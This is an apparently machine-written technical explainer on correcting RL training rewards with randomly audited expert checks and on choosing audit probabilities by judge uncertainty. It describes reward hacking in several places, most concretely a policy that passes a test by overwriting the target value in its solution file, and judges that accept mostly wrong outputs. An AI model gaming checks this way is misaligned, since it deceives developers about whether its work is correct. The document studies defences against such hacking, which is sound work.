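# Choosing audit probabilities by judge uncertainty when expert checks correct training rewards

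## What is a corrected training reward, and where does the audit probability enter?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model, called the policy, writes outputs to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because every output needs a score, the scorer is usually cheap and automatic, such as a few unit tests for a program or a second language model that grades answers. This scorer is the judge, and its score is f. A better check often exists, such as a full test suite or a specialist who reads the answer closely, but it costs too much to run on every output.

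The judge scores every output, and an expert checks a few that the developer draws at random. Where the two disagree, the developer corrects the reward, scaling up the correction to account for the outputs nobody checked. The chance that a given output goes to the expert is its audit probability, q. Uniform auditing gives every output the same q. But judges are more reliable on some outputs than on others, so the developer could instead raise q where the judge is uncertain, where several judges disagree, or where past errors predict another one. Statisticians worked out much of the theory decades ago, but there is little evidence from actual training runs, and it is recent.

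### Why training on judge scores reinforces the judge's mistakes

In a policy-gradient method, each output y_i to a prompt x_i carries a number A_i, its advantage, which is positive if training should make the output more likely and negative if less. The gradient ∇ log π(y_i | x_i) is the direction of parameter change that raises the output's log-probability fastest. To a first approximation, a batch moves the parameters along

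g = Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x_i).

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. This difference is often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ran GRPO on Countdown-Code, a task that shows how a fallible judge can reward wrong outputs. The policy has to write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers and reaches a given target, and the judge runs a test. A passing output receives a reward of 1.2 and a well-formed failure receives 0.2. But the policy can pass by overwriting the target in its own solution file with the value of its expression. Such an output is an accepted error, meaning that the judge accepts it and the expert would reject it. Suppose that in a group of eight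 outputs, one solves the problem, three overwrite the target and four fail. The mean reward is 0.7, so all four passing outputs get an advantage of +0.5, and each accepted error has the same weight in the update as the solution. If the expert's verdicts set the rewards, the mean would be 0.325, the solution would get an advantage of +0.875 and each accepted error would get −0.125.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ran this kind of training on a toy task. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

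They also derived when accepted errors become more likely relative to correct outputs, for an idealised training process with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. This depends partly on the errors' share of accepted outputs, because a larger share gives them a larger part in the reward gradient. It also depends on whether the parameter changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour errors over correct outputs, an effect that can help or hinder the errors. In their simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved along with the judge's score when errors started at 10% of accepted outputs, improved and then declined at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

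More scores from the same judge cannot guarantee that its errors will be detected, because a general guarantee needs information about correctness from outside the judge. Suppose the judge gives identical scores in two worlds, but every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training leaves the same record in both, including the gradients, so an alarm based on that record goes off equally often in each. This is a worst-case result, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a method without expert labels may still succeed on a particular task.

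When the judge is a language model, its errors also tend to be biased in one direction. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite evidence that such judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Using a larger batch does not average these errors away, and adding a few human labels to a large pool of judge labels generally does not help either.

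### Building the correction

When audits are rare, replacing the judge's score with the expert's label whenever there is one corrects little of the judge's error on average. Suppose the judge scores an output at f = 0.9, the expert would score it at Y = 0, and the audit probability is q = 0.1. The reward is then 0 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 0.81, so training still rewards this kind of output almost as much as before.

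The repair fails because an audited output stands for ten outputs of its kind and corrects only itself. So the correction has to grow by a factor of ten. Write Y − f for the residual, the expert label minus the judge score, and let Z be 1 if the random draw selects the output and 0 if it does not. The corrected reward is

f + (Z/q)(Y − f).

If the expert does not check the output, Z is 0 and the reward stays at 0.9. If the expert does, the reward is 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, which is the expert's label.

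The particular numbers do not matter. Z equals 1 with probability q, so Z/q averages q/q = 1, and

E[f + (Z/q)(Y − f)] = f + (Y − f) = Y.

The judge score drops out. An excellent judge and a perverse one lead to the same mean reward.

The audit probability therefore enters twice, as the chance of the draw and in the audit weight 1/q, and the two cancel in the mean but not in the variance. The variance of the corrected reward over the draw is (Y − f)²(1 − q)/q, which here is 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. That gives a standard deviation of 2.7 for a reward whose two possible labels might be 0 and 1. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) averages the same corrected reward formula over many items to estimate a population mean. The variance of that estimate has two parts: the spread of the labels themselves, which would remain if the expert checked everything, and the average of (Y − f)²(1/q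 − 1), which is added by checking only some items. For a fixed set of outputs, the choice of q changes the second part but not the mean.

Training uses a gradient, g, computed from the corrected rewards. Li and colleagues prove that, averaged over the audit draw, g equals the gradient that a full audit would have given, provided the advantages are centred by subtracting the group mean, with no division afterwards. Each centred advantage is a linear function of the rewards in its group, so its average also matches the full-audit value. The audits within a group need not be independent of one another. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is not linear and breaks the result. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers break it for the parameter step, even where it holds for g.

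In their Countdown-Code runs, Li and colleagues wanted accepted errors to average a reward of −0.8, below the 0.2 for an honest failure, and they audited 28% of accepted outputs. An accepted error that the audit caught therefore received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94.

Moya and colleagues apply the weight to the gradient and leave the reward unchanged. They estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, weighting each audited error by 1/q, and steer the update away from that direction. The estimate is correct on average, though a single batch can point the wrong way. On the digit task, their method reached 97.2% correctness when the expert checked every accepted output and 95.2% when the expert checked a quarter of them, compared with 2.2% for plain GRPO.

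### Conditions for the correction to work

Where q is zero, the expert never checks the output and the reward stays at f, so q has to be positive for every output on which the judge may err. Li's and Moya's groups both audit only accepted outputs, which is safe in their set-ups because they assume a judge that never rejects a correct output. If the judge does reject correct outputs, rejected outputs need a positive q too. q should stay positive even where the judge is very confident, because that confidence comes from the judge itself and Moya's result about the two worlds applies to it as well. A tiny positive q technically meets the condition but makes the weights very large.

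The recorded q must also be the probability used in the draw. Suppose the log shows 0.2 for the output above, but the true chance was 0.1. The mean reward is then 0.9 + (0.1/0.2)(0 − 0.9) = 0.45, so half of the judge's error remains. This mismatch arises easily when outputs are audited at different rates but their corrections are weighted equally. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on data with measurement error, warns that uniform weights on a non-uniform audit sample can correct too much or too little. Each correction must be weighted by the inverse of its own inclusion probability.

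The developer can base the audit probability q on the prompt, the output, the judge's score and anything else already known, but has to set it before anyone sees the label. If a reviewer skims the selected outputs and records labels only for the bad ones, the logged probability is still 0.1 for all of them, but the real probability of labeling a good output is zero. A correct answer that the judge scored at 0.3 then keeps a reward of 0.3.

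The judge's score for an output also must not depend on the expert's label for that output. Suppose the developer retrains the judge on the new label and then puts the updated score into the formula for the same output. If the retrained judge reproduces the label, f and the residual are both 0, so the audited output gets a reward of 0 instead of −8.1. Unaudited outputs of the same kind still get 0.9, so the average is 0.81, as it was under the naive repair.

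Training can use expert labels from earlier batches to improve the judge and adjust the audit probabilities for the current batch. Zrnic and Candès take items one at a time and let the predictor and the sampling rule at step t depend on everything observed up to step t − 1. Given that past, each corrected value still has the right mean, although the steps are no longer independent.

All of this concerns the expert's label Y, whether or not that label is correct. Moya and colleagues assume exact labels in their proof, but if the expert makes systematic mistakes, the corrected reward reproduces them in full.

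### What "doubly robust" means here

Statisticians call estimators of this form doubly robust. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) explains the term with problems such as web advertising, where a site learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but not whether they would have clicked on others. To estimate the value of a different way of choosing advertisements, the site can model the missing clicks, which risks bias, or reweight the recorded clicks using the probabilities with which it chose the advertisements, which gives noisy estimates. The doubly robust estimator does both, and it is unbiased if either the model of rewards or the recorded probabilities are correct.

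The auditing version follows from the logging example above. If the true probability is q and the log shows q′, the mean reward misses Y by

(1 − q/q′)(f − Y).

The bias is the product of two errors, one in the recorded probability and one in the judge, so it is zero when either error is zero. This protection is useful in web search and advertising because, as Dudík and colleagues note, engineering constraints make a perfect estimate of the past probabilities rare. In an audit scheme, the developer's own program makes the draw and can record the exact probability, a situation they call perfect logging. The error in the recorded probability is then zero, and the estimator is unbiased whatever the judge does.

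The judge still affects the noise. The table compares the corrected reward with a version that ignores the judge (f = 0), for one wrong and one right output, both with a judge score of 0.9 and q = 0.1.

| Output | Score used | Reward if unaudited | Reward if audited | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (Y = 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | −8.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Wrong (Y = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
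| Right (Y = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Right (Y = 1) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The judge cuts the noise tenfold on the right output but adds noise on the wrong one, where there would be none without a judge. Whether a judge helps overall depends on how its errors are spread over the outputs the policy writes.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a similar name, but it uses no audits and so has no audit probability. It trains on pairs of answers for which a human has already said which is better. The method uses a model of human preferences and a reference policy, meaning the model that wrote the answers. It is consistent (it converges on the right result as data accumulate) if either of these is correctly specified. Its weights are ratios of the probabilities that two policies assign to the same answer. Double robustness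 matters more in this setting because the developer may not know which model or mixture of models wrote the answers, and then has to estimate the reference policy.

### Where the estimator comes from

The weight 1/q comes from survey sampling. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed how to estimate a population total from a sample whose members had unequal chances of selection, by dividing each sampled value by its chance of selection. When m audits are drawn uniformly from N outputs, every weight is N/m. *Don't Match the Noise* treats this as a special case of a more general weighting. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976, and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994, developed estimators that add a prediction for every unit and apply the weights only to the residuals. This method is called augmented inverse probability weighting, and Zrnic and Candès identify their formula, the corrected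 reward above, as essentially an instance of it.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the uniform case with a machine-learning model as the predictor. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the estimate as the average loss on the labelled items plus λ times a correction. The correction is the average loss under judge labels on the unlabelled pool minus the average loss under judge labels on the labelled items. If the labelled items are a fair sample, both terms of the correction estimate the same quantity and their difference averages zero, so any λ leaves the estimate unbiased. At λ = 0 the judge labels are not used, and λ = 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference. The gradient at each training step can be estimated in the same way without bias, provided λ comes from past batches rather than the current one.

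Several training methods for human preference data rest on this idea. Xia and colleagues estimate the judge's error on the human-labelled pairs and subtract it from the training loss. When a different model wrote those pairs, they also reweight by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, since the labelled pairs are then no longer a fair sample. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train image generators in *DeDPO* and arrive at almost the same formula as the corrected reward. A pair without a human label keeps its cheap label. A pair with a human label gets the cheap label plus the residual divided by the share of pairs that humans labelled, so the residual is multiplied by ten if they labelled one pair in ten. They prove that the resulting loss is unbiased however bad the cheap labels are. They also tried weights that differ from pair to pair and found little gain, but they often drew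 the pairs for human labelling uniformly, which leaves little room for such weights to help.

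## Which audit probabilities give the least noise?

Any positive, correctly recorded audit probabilities give the right mean reward, so the developer can choose the ones that give the least noise for a limited number of expert labels. The developer can calculate these exactly if they know how large the judge's errors tend to be on each kind of output, but in practice they have to estimate this. Everything below is a derivation, except for two training experiments near the end.

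### The best probabilities for a fixed number of audits

Suppose a batch has N outputs and the developer can afford B audits on average, so the audit probabilities add up to B. Each output gets its own independent draw. The draw adds a variance of (Y_i − f_i)²(1/q_i − 1) to the corrected reward of output i, and the variances of independent draws add up. Nobody knows the residual before the audit, but the developer may know its typical size on outputs of that kind. Call this the error size, e_i. It is the root mean square residual, so e_i² is the average of (Y_i − f_i)² over such outputs. The expected audit variance of the batch's total reward is

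V = Σ e_i²(1/q_i − 1) = Σ e_i²/q_i − Σ e_i².

Only the first sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ e_i)² = (Σ (e_i/√q_i) · √q_i)² ≤ (Σ e_i²/q_i)(Σ q_i) = B Σ e_i²/q_i.

So the first sum is at least (Σ e_i)²/B. It reaches that minimum only when e_i/√q_i is proportional to √q_i, which means that q_i is proportional to e_i:

q_i = B e_i / Σ e_j.

We can reach the same answer by asking where a little more audit probability would reduce variance most. An audited residual of typical size e changes the reward by e/q, and raising q lowers the output's variance at a rate of (e/q)². If e/q is larger for one output than for another, moving some audit probability from the second to the first reduces the total variance. This stops helping when e/q is the same for every output, so the best probabilities give audited corrections the same typical size across the batch.

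Zrnic and Candès derive this rule for estimating a population mean and note that the same minimization appears in importance sampling and survey sampling. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive it for human audits of a language-model judge, where a firm has to find the best of several customer-service systems. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) adds further weights to the estimator to account for labelers who vary in effort, and the best sampling probability is still proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

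Expert labels may themselves be noisy. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which uses the same corrected estimate to train language agents, works out the variance for that case. If repeated labels of one output scatter with variance σ² around a mean Δ, then e² = σ² + (Δ − f)², and the corrected reward has variance

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(Δ − f)².

The part that depends on q is still e²/q, so the best q is still proportional to e. But e now includes the variation in the expert's own labels, so the developer should audit more where those labels are erratic, even if the judge is right on average there.

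A constant error counts towards e as much as an erratic one. If the judge always scores one kind of output 0.3 too high, e is 0.3 for those outputs. Subtracting 0.3 from f for them would be better than adding audits, because e then drops to zero.

### How many more labels uniform auditing needs

Under uniform auditing every q is B/N, and the first sum in V becomes N Σ e_i²/B. Suppose the developer raises the uniform budget to B′ so that the noise matches what the best probabilities achieve with B. The term −Σ e_i² is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves N Σ e_i²/B′ = (Σ e_i)²/B, or

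B′/B = N Σ e_i² / (Σ e_i)² = 1 + CV².

CV is the coefficient of variation of e, which is the standard deviation of e across the outputs divided by its mean. If the judge is equally unreliable on every output, CV is zero and varying the audit probabilities by uncertainty does not reduce the noise.

Ao and colleagues prove that uniform auditing can be arbitrarily less efficient than the best rule when errors vary enough. But if the best rule audits B of N outputs, uniform auditing needs at most N/B times as many labels to match it, because auditing all N outputs removes the audit noise completely. For a developer who audits a tenth of the outputs, the best rule can therefore reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of ten.

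The best probabilities save few labels when e varies only moderately between outputs. If e is twice as large on half of the outputs as on the other half, 1 + CV² is 1.11, and the best probabilities save about a tenth of the labels.

For a more uneven case, take 1,000 outputs and 100 audits. The judge gives right-or-wrong verdicts. On 900 outputs, the confident ones, it errs 1% of the time, and on the other 100, the doubtful ones, it errs 40% of the time. A wrong verdict has a squared residual of 1 and a right one has 0, so e² is the error rate, and e is 0.1 for the confident outputs and about 0.632 for the doubtful ones. The sum of e over the batch is 90 + 63.2 = 153.2. The best audit probabilities are then

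- 100 × 0.1/153.2 ≈ 0.065 for a confident output, and
- 100 × 0.632/153.2 ≈ 0.41 for a doubtful one.

On average, 59 audits go to confident outputs and 41 to doubtful ones, although about 9 of the judge's errors are among the confident outputs and 40 are among the doubtful ones. The audit variance is 153.2²/100 − 49 ≈ 186, compared with 49/0.1 − 49 = 441 under uniform auditing. If the developer uses the corrected rewards to count the correct outputs in the batch, the standard deviation of the count falls from 21 to about 13.6. Uniform auditing would need about 209 audits to reach the same variance, since 1 + CV² is 2.09 here.

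The formula fails when it gives a probability above 1, which happens in the example once the budget passes about 242 audits. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) cap the probabilities at 1, a limit they say earlier work had not accounted for. Every output with e above some threshold gets q = 1, and the rest share the remaining budget in proportion to e. With 300 audits, the expert would check all 100 doubtful outputs, and each confident output would have a probability of 200/900 ≈ 0.22. The cap can only raise the noise above what the formula predicts, so uniform auditing now needs at most 1 + CV² times as many labels to match it. With 300 audits, that upper bound is 626 labels, but 609 are enough.

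### Why right-or-wrong labels call for a square root

Let r be the probability that the judge's verdict on an output is wrong. As in the example, e² = r, so the best audit probability q is proportional to √r. If the judge is 40 times as likely to be wrong on one output as on another, the first should be about 6.3 times as likely to be audited.

It may seem more natural to make q proportional to r itself, so that an output with twice the risk gets twice the chance of an audit. But then q_i = B r_i/Σ r_j, and

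Σ r_i/q_i = N Σ r_j/B,

which is exactly the value for uniform auditing. However well the developer knows the error probabilities, this way of using them saves nothing, provided no q reaches 1. The table shows what happens in the example.

| Rule | q, confident | q, doubtful | Variance from confident outputs | Variance from doubtful outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 81 | 360 | 441 |
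| Proportional to √r | 0.065 | 0.413 | 129 | 57 | 186 |
| Proportional to r | 0.020 | 0.816 | 432 | 9 | 441 |

When q is proportional to r, the expert finds most of the errors among the outputs the judge is unsure about, so those errors add almost no noise. But an output the judge is confident about has only about a 2% chance of an audit, so when the expert finds an error there, the correction has a weight of 49. The batch has only about nine errors among these outputs, and they produce nearly all of the variance.

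More generally, if q is proportional to r^a, the first sum in V is (Σ r^a)(Σ r^(1−a))/B. Swapping a and 1 − a leaves this unchanged, so exponents equally far above and below 1/2 give the same variance. The variance is lowest at a = 1/2, the square root, and every exponent between 0 and 1 does better than uniform auditing when r varies. In the example, exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 both give a variance of about 238, so the exponent does not need to be exact.

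Developers can easily adopt the linear rule by accident. Zrnic and Candès point out that if the sampling probability could depend on the label, the best one would be proportional to |Y − f|, and they suggest training a model to predict |Y − f| from what is known beforehand. With right-or-wrong verdicts, |Y − f| is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so a model that predicts its average is predicting r, and the developer still has to take the square root. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) fits a model of the squared residual, which makes the need for a square root clearer.

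For binary labels, Zrnic and Candès make the sampling probability proportional to a different measure of uncertainty, 2 min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label 1. How well this works depends on f, which they describe as the more likely of the two labels, so it is a thresholded verdict. If p is calibrated, meaning that outputs with p = 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the verdict is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Their measure is then twice r, and the rule on its own has the same variance as uniform auditing. They mix it with uniform auditing to avoid very small probabilities, and this also removes most of the excess variance. In the example, an equal mix, their default when they label items in sequence, gives probabilities of 0.060 and 0.458 and a variance of about 188, compared with the minimum of 186.

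A judge can also report the probability itself as its score, so that f = p. The residual is then 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, and

e² = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The best audit probability q is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Angelopoulos and colleagues use this form for their binary tasks, estimating the squared error as p(1 − p) and sampling in proportion to its square root. Suppose the judge in the example reports calibrated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 instead of verdicts. The best audit probabilities are then about 0.072 and 0.354, with a variance of 159. Uniform auditing gives a variance of 296 and would need about 171 audits to match. Both variances are lower than they were with verdicts, which is a reason to keep the probabilities rather than round them to verdicts. Targeted auditing also saves less when the judge reports probabilities.

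With f = p, the unmixed min(p, 1 − p) rule is worse than uniform auditing, and its variance in the example is 433. If the judge is calibrated and no q reaches 1, the rule's variance exceeds that of uniform auditing by (N Σ m² − (Σ m)²)/B, where m = min(p, 1 − p). This difference is never negative, so the rule cannot beat uniform auditing under those conditions.

### From the mean reward to the policy gradient

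An average reward is useful for evaluation, but training uses rewards only through the gradient g = Σ A_i s_i, where s_i is short for ∇ log π(y_i | x_i). Suppose first that each advantage is the corrected reward minus a baseline that does not depend on the audits. The audits then add this error to g:

Σ (Z_i/q_i − 1)(Y_i − f_i) s_i.

Each term is a vector multiplied by a random number with mean zero. For independent draws, the expected squared length of the sum is

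Σ e_i² ‖s_i‖² (1/q_i − 1),

where ‖s_i‖ is the length, or norm, of the vector s_i. This is V again with e_i‖s_i‖ in place of e_i. The same proof therefore applies, and the best q_i is proportional to e_i‖s_i‖. Uniform auditing needs 1 + CV² times as many labels here too, but CV is now the coefficient of variation of the product.

Statisticians use a similar rule for regression. To estimate a regression coefficient, Zrnic and Candès multiply the error size by a factor that measures how strongly an item's label moves that coefficient. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for all coefficients at once, using the length of a vector as the factor.

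The norm can outweigh a large difference in judge error. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two answers to a prompt, and its parameters are the two logits, the numbers from which it computes the answers' probabilities. For an answer with probability p, the norm is √2(1 − p), so no reward can do much in one step to an answer that the policy already gives almost every time. If the policy gives an answer 99% of the time and the judge is wrong about it 40% of the time, e‖s‖ is 0.632 × 0.014 ≈ 0.009. If, on another prompt, the policy gives an answer half of the time and the judge is wrong about it 1% of the time, e‖s‖ is 0.1 × 0.71 ≈ 0.07. The second answer should be about eight times as likely to get an audit, although the judge is wrong about the first 40 times as often.

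The factor changes slightly in GRPO, where a correction to one output also shifts the group's mean reward, and with it the advantages of the other outputs. Collecting the terms for each reward R_i in a group gives

Σ (R_i − R̄) s_i = Σ R_i (s_i − s̄),

where R̄ and s̄ are the group averages. The best q_i is then proportional to e_i‖s_i − s̄‖, as long as the algorithm does not also divide by the group's standard deviation. An output whose gradient is close to the group average needs few audits, however unreliable the judge is on it.

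Errors can also cancel within a group. Suppose that all eight outputs in the Countdown-Code task overwrite the target, and that the judge gives each a reward of 1.2 where the expert would give 0.2. All the advantages are zero under either set of rewards, so the judge's eight errors have no effect on the update. Independent audits would still add noise, because they would correct some of the rewards and leave the others, creating differences between rewards that should be equal. The developer can remove this noise by auditing either the whole group or none of it.

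Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, choose which expert labels to get based on how much the advantages change. Their judge is a majority vote among the policy's own answers, and an expert label is the correct answer to a prompt. For each prompt, they measure the distance d between the advantages under the majority answer and under the correct answer. They prove that a larger d lowers the upper bound on how well the two resulting gradients can align. When the vectors s_i have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between the two gradients for a group of G outputs is exactly 1 − d²/(2G).

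They also trained models with labels for only the 20% of prompts with the largest distance. This tested the idea but is not a usable method, because computing the distance requires labels for all prompts. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 39.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.5% when they chose prompts at random. For a 4-billion-parameter model it was 35.0% compared with 32.2%, and for a 1.7-billion-parameter model there was no gain (22.8% compared with 22.9%). These results support the view that a label is more useful the more it changes the update, but they do not test the formula for q, because the runs did not reweight anything.

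The same algebra applies to the gradient correction of Moya and colleagues. If r_i is the probability that accepted output i is an error, the part of their estimate's variance that depends on q is Σ r_i‖s_i‖²/q_i, and the best q_i is proportional to √r_i ‖s_i‖.

### What the gradient norm costs

Training software normally computes the gradient of a whole batch in one backward pass, which returns the sum Σ A_i s_i and not the separate vectors. The developer would have to run a backward pass for each output to get the norms, draw the audits, and then run another pass with the corrected rewards. This roughly doubles the gradient computation. Storing the vectors would avoid the second pass but takes too much memory. For example, Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model on 256 outputs per step in their Countdown-Code runs. At two bytes per parameter, one vector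 takes about 6 gigabytes and all 256 take about 1.5 terabytes.

A substitute that takes less compute is the gradient with respect to the logits alone, which can be calculated from the token probabilities the policy has already computed. It ignores how the network's parameters affect the logits. A poor substitute makes the audits less efficient, but the mean gradient stays correct. The advantage distance of Wang and colleagues needs no gradients, but it treats the outputs' gradient vectors as equally important.

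Even an exact calculation requires choosing a norm. The squared Euclidean norm counts noise in every parameter equally, although some parameters affect the policy's behaviour much more than others. If the optimizer multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix M before each step, the noise in the step depends on ‖M s_i‖, so q should depend on that norm. The vector s_i should also include any other factor the algorithm applies to an output, such as division by the output's length.

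### When audits differ in price

So far each audit has cost one label. If checking output i costs c_i and the budget limits the expected total cost Σ c_i q_i, the same argument gives

q_i proportional to e_i‖s_i‖/√c_i.

If two outputs have the same e‖s‖ but one costs four times as much to check, the developer should audit the more expensive one with half the probability. On average, the developer still spends twice as much on checking that output.

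Audit prices differ in this way when the developer audits whole groups and sends only accepted outputs to the expert, since auditing a group with k accepted outputs then takes k labels. Li and colleagues analyse a correction of this kind. It takes the change that a full audit would make to each advantage in the group, divides it by the group's audit probability q, and applies the result only if the group is selected for audit. This random selection gives each advantage a variance of (1 − q)/q times its squared change. To minimise the total variance of the advantages, the developer should set q proportional to the expected size (root mean square) of the group's advantage change, divided by √k.

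They also tried unequal group probabilities in training. In one Countdown-Code run, the audit probability fell as the number of accepted outputs rose, but never below 0.1. They chose the probabilities to reduce the variance of the corrected advantages. Accuracy on held-out problems was 6.8 percentage points higher than with uniform group audits at the same expected budget (95% interval 5.4 to 8.1). This training result is direct evidence that better audit probabilities can help, but it comes from a single seed. Choosing the probabilities also took 5,250 expert labels on a separate set of groups, about three and a half times the 1,498 in the training budget.

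The price of an expert label relative to a judge score also affects how many audits to buy in the first place. For estimating a mean, Angelopoulos and colleagues let the developer trade more outputs with few audits against fewer outputs with many. When no q reaches 1, their solution is

q_i = e_i √( (c_judge/c_expert) / (Var(Y) − mean e²) ).

Ao and colleagues give $0.01 for a judge call and $0.20 for a human review as typical prices. At those prices, if 80% of the outputs in the 1,000-output example are correct, Var(Y) is 0.16 and the best probabilities are about 0.067 and 0.42, for an average audit rate of 10%. If an expert label costs a thousand times as much as a judge score, the average falls to about 1.5%. If the judge's mean squared error is close to or above the variance of the labels, it is best to send every output to the expert, because the judge's scores then add more noise than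 they remove.

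## How can a system tell where its judge is likely to be wrong?

The best audit probabilities depend on the error size e, which the developer has to estimate before any expert sees the output. The estimates rank outputs correctly if the judge is wrong more often on outputs with higher estimates. They are calibrated if the judge is wrong on, for example, 10% of the outputs with a predicted error rate of 10%. Ranking matters more for auditing, because a developer with some expert labels can rescale the estimates later.

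Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information, and 1 means perfect ranking. A signal with a moderate AUROC saves few labels. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of outputs and a signal flags 30% of outputs as doubtful. With an AUROC of 0.65, the error rate is 36% among flagged outputs and 13% among the rest, and uniform auditing needs only 6% more labels than the best probabilities based on the flag. With an AUROC of 0.85, the error rates are 57% and 4%, and uniform auditing needs 48% more labels.

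### Signals from a single judge

A judge that picks from a fixed list of verdicts computes a probability for each one, and the developer can read these probabilities without extra computation. As derived earlier, the estimate of e² is 1 − p for a verdict with probability p, or p(1 − p) if the probability itself serves as the score. The probabilities are less useful when the judge writes its reasoning first. The verdict's probability then depends on that reasoning, so it can be close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong.

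In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two models that return only such probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on nine sets of human-graded outputs. On six of the seven sets that mostly use graded scales, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev's confidence and 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider's. On the seventh, essays by language learners, it was 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 0.84 for Jev on pairs of answers matched for style. But on prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in that study was near chance and still confident.

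The developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence. This works with any language model, but the stated figures tend to be too high. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two alternatives. One asks for ten judgments and uses the share that agree with the majority as the confidence. The other uses a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The table gives the expected calibration error for six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

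| Source of confidence | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.074–0.213 | 0.107–0.263 | 0.007–0.078 |
| Agreement among ten judgments | 0.109–0.261 | 0.105–0.259 | 0.031–0.249 |
| Probe trained on labelled verdicts | 0.018–0.075 | 0.048–0.135 | 0.067–0.190 |

Stated confidence does best on RewardBench, where the judges are right most of the time, so overconfidence does little harm. A judge that always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time. But because its confidence never varies, an audit rule based on it would give every output the same chance of being checked.

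Developers can correct a judge's overconfidence by using past audits to map each confidence level to an observed error rate. But the map may not carry over to other tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this as a separate way for calibration to fail, which can occur even if nothing is optimizing against the judge. Fitting the map on audits from the training run itself is safer.

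Repeated judgments measure how much the judge's score varies by chance. Let m be the judge's average score for an output over many repetitions, and v the variance of a single score around m. If the developer uses one judgment as f, the expected squared residual is

e² = (Y − m)² + v.

Repeated judgments of the same output give an estimate of v, the variance of the scores, but no information about (Y − m)², the squared error of their mean. A judge that favours long answers, for example, may favour them in all ten judgments. If a wrong answer, with Y = 0, gets scores that average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then v is 0.0025 and e² is about 0.81, so the judge looks very reliable even though it is badly wrong.

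*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses the variance v of each output's score to decide how many times to query the judge about it. This is a good use of v because the goal is to estimate m. Auditing, however, is concerned with the gap between m and the expert's label.

### Disagreement between judges

With several judges, the developer can measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of their scores, or as the share of judges that vote against the majority. Reward models are trained on examples of human preferences to score outputs. For these, the developer can save compute by training several small scoring heads on top of one language model and taking the standard deviation of their scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several such methods and found that the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most. All the heads use the same internal representation of the output, so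 their scores are unlikely to differ because of something the representation leaves out.

Reward models can also give different scores while agreeing on how the answers compare. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that comparisons between answers determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. One model may score two answers at 1 and 2 while another scores them at 5 and 6, but both rate the second answer one point higher. Subtracting each model's average over the group of answers before comparing the scores removes this false disagreement.

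One measure of uncertainty comes from a single model that compares two answers and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. The model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

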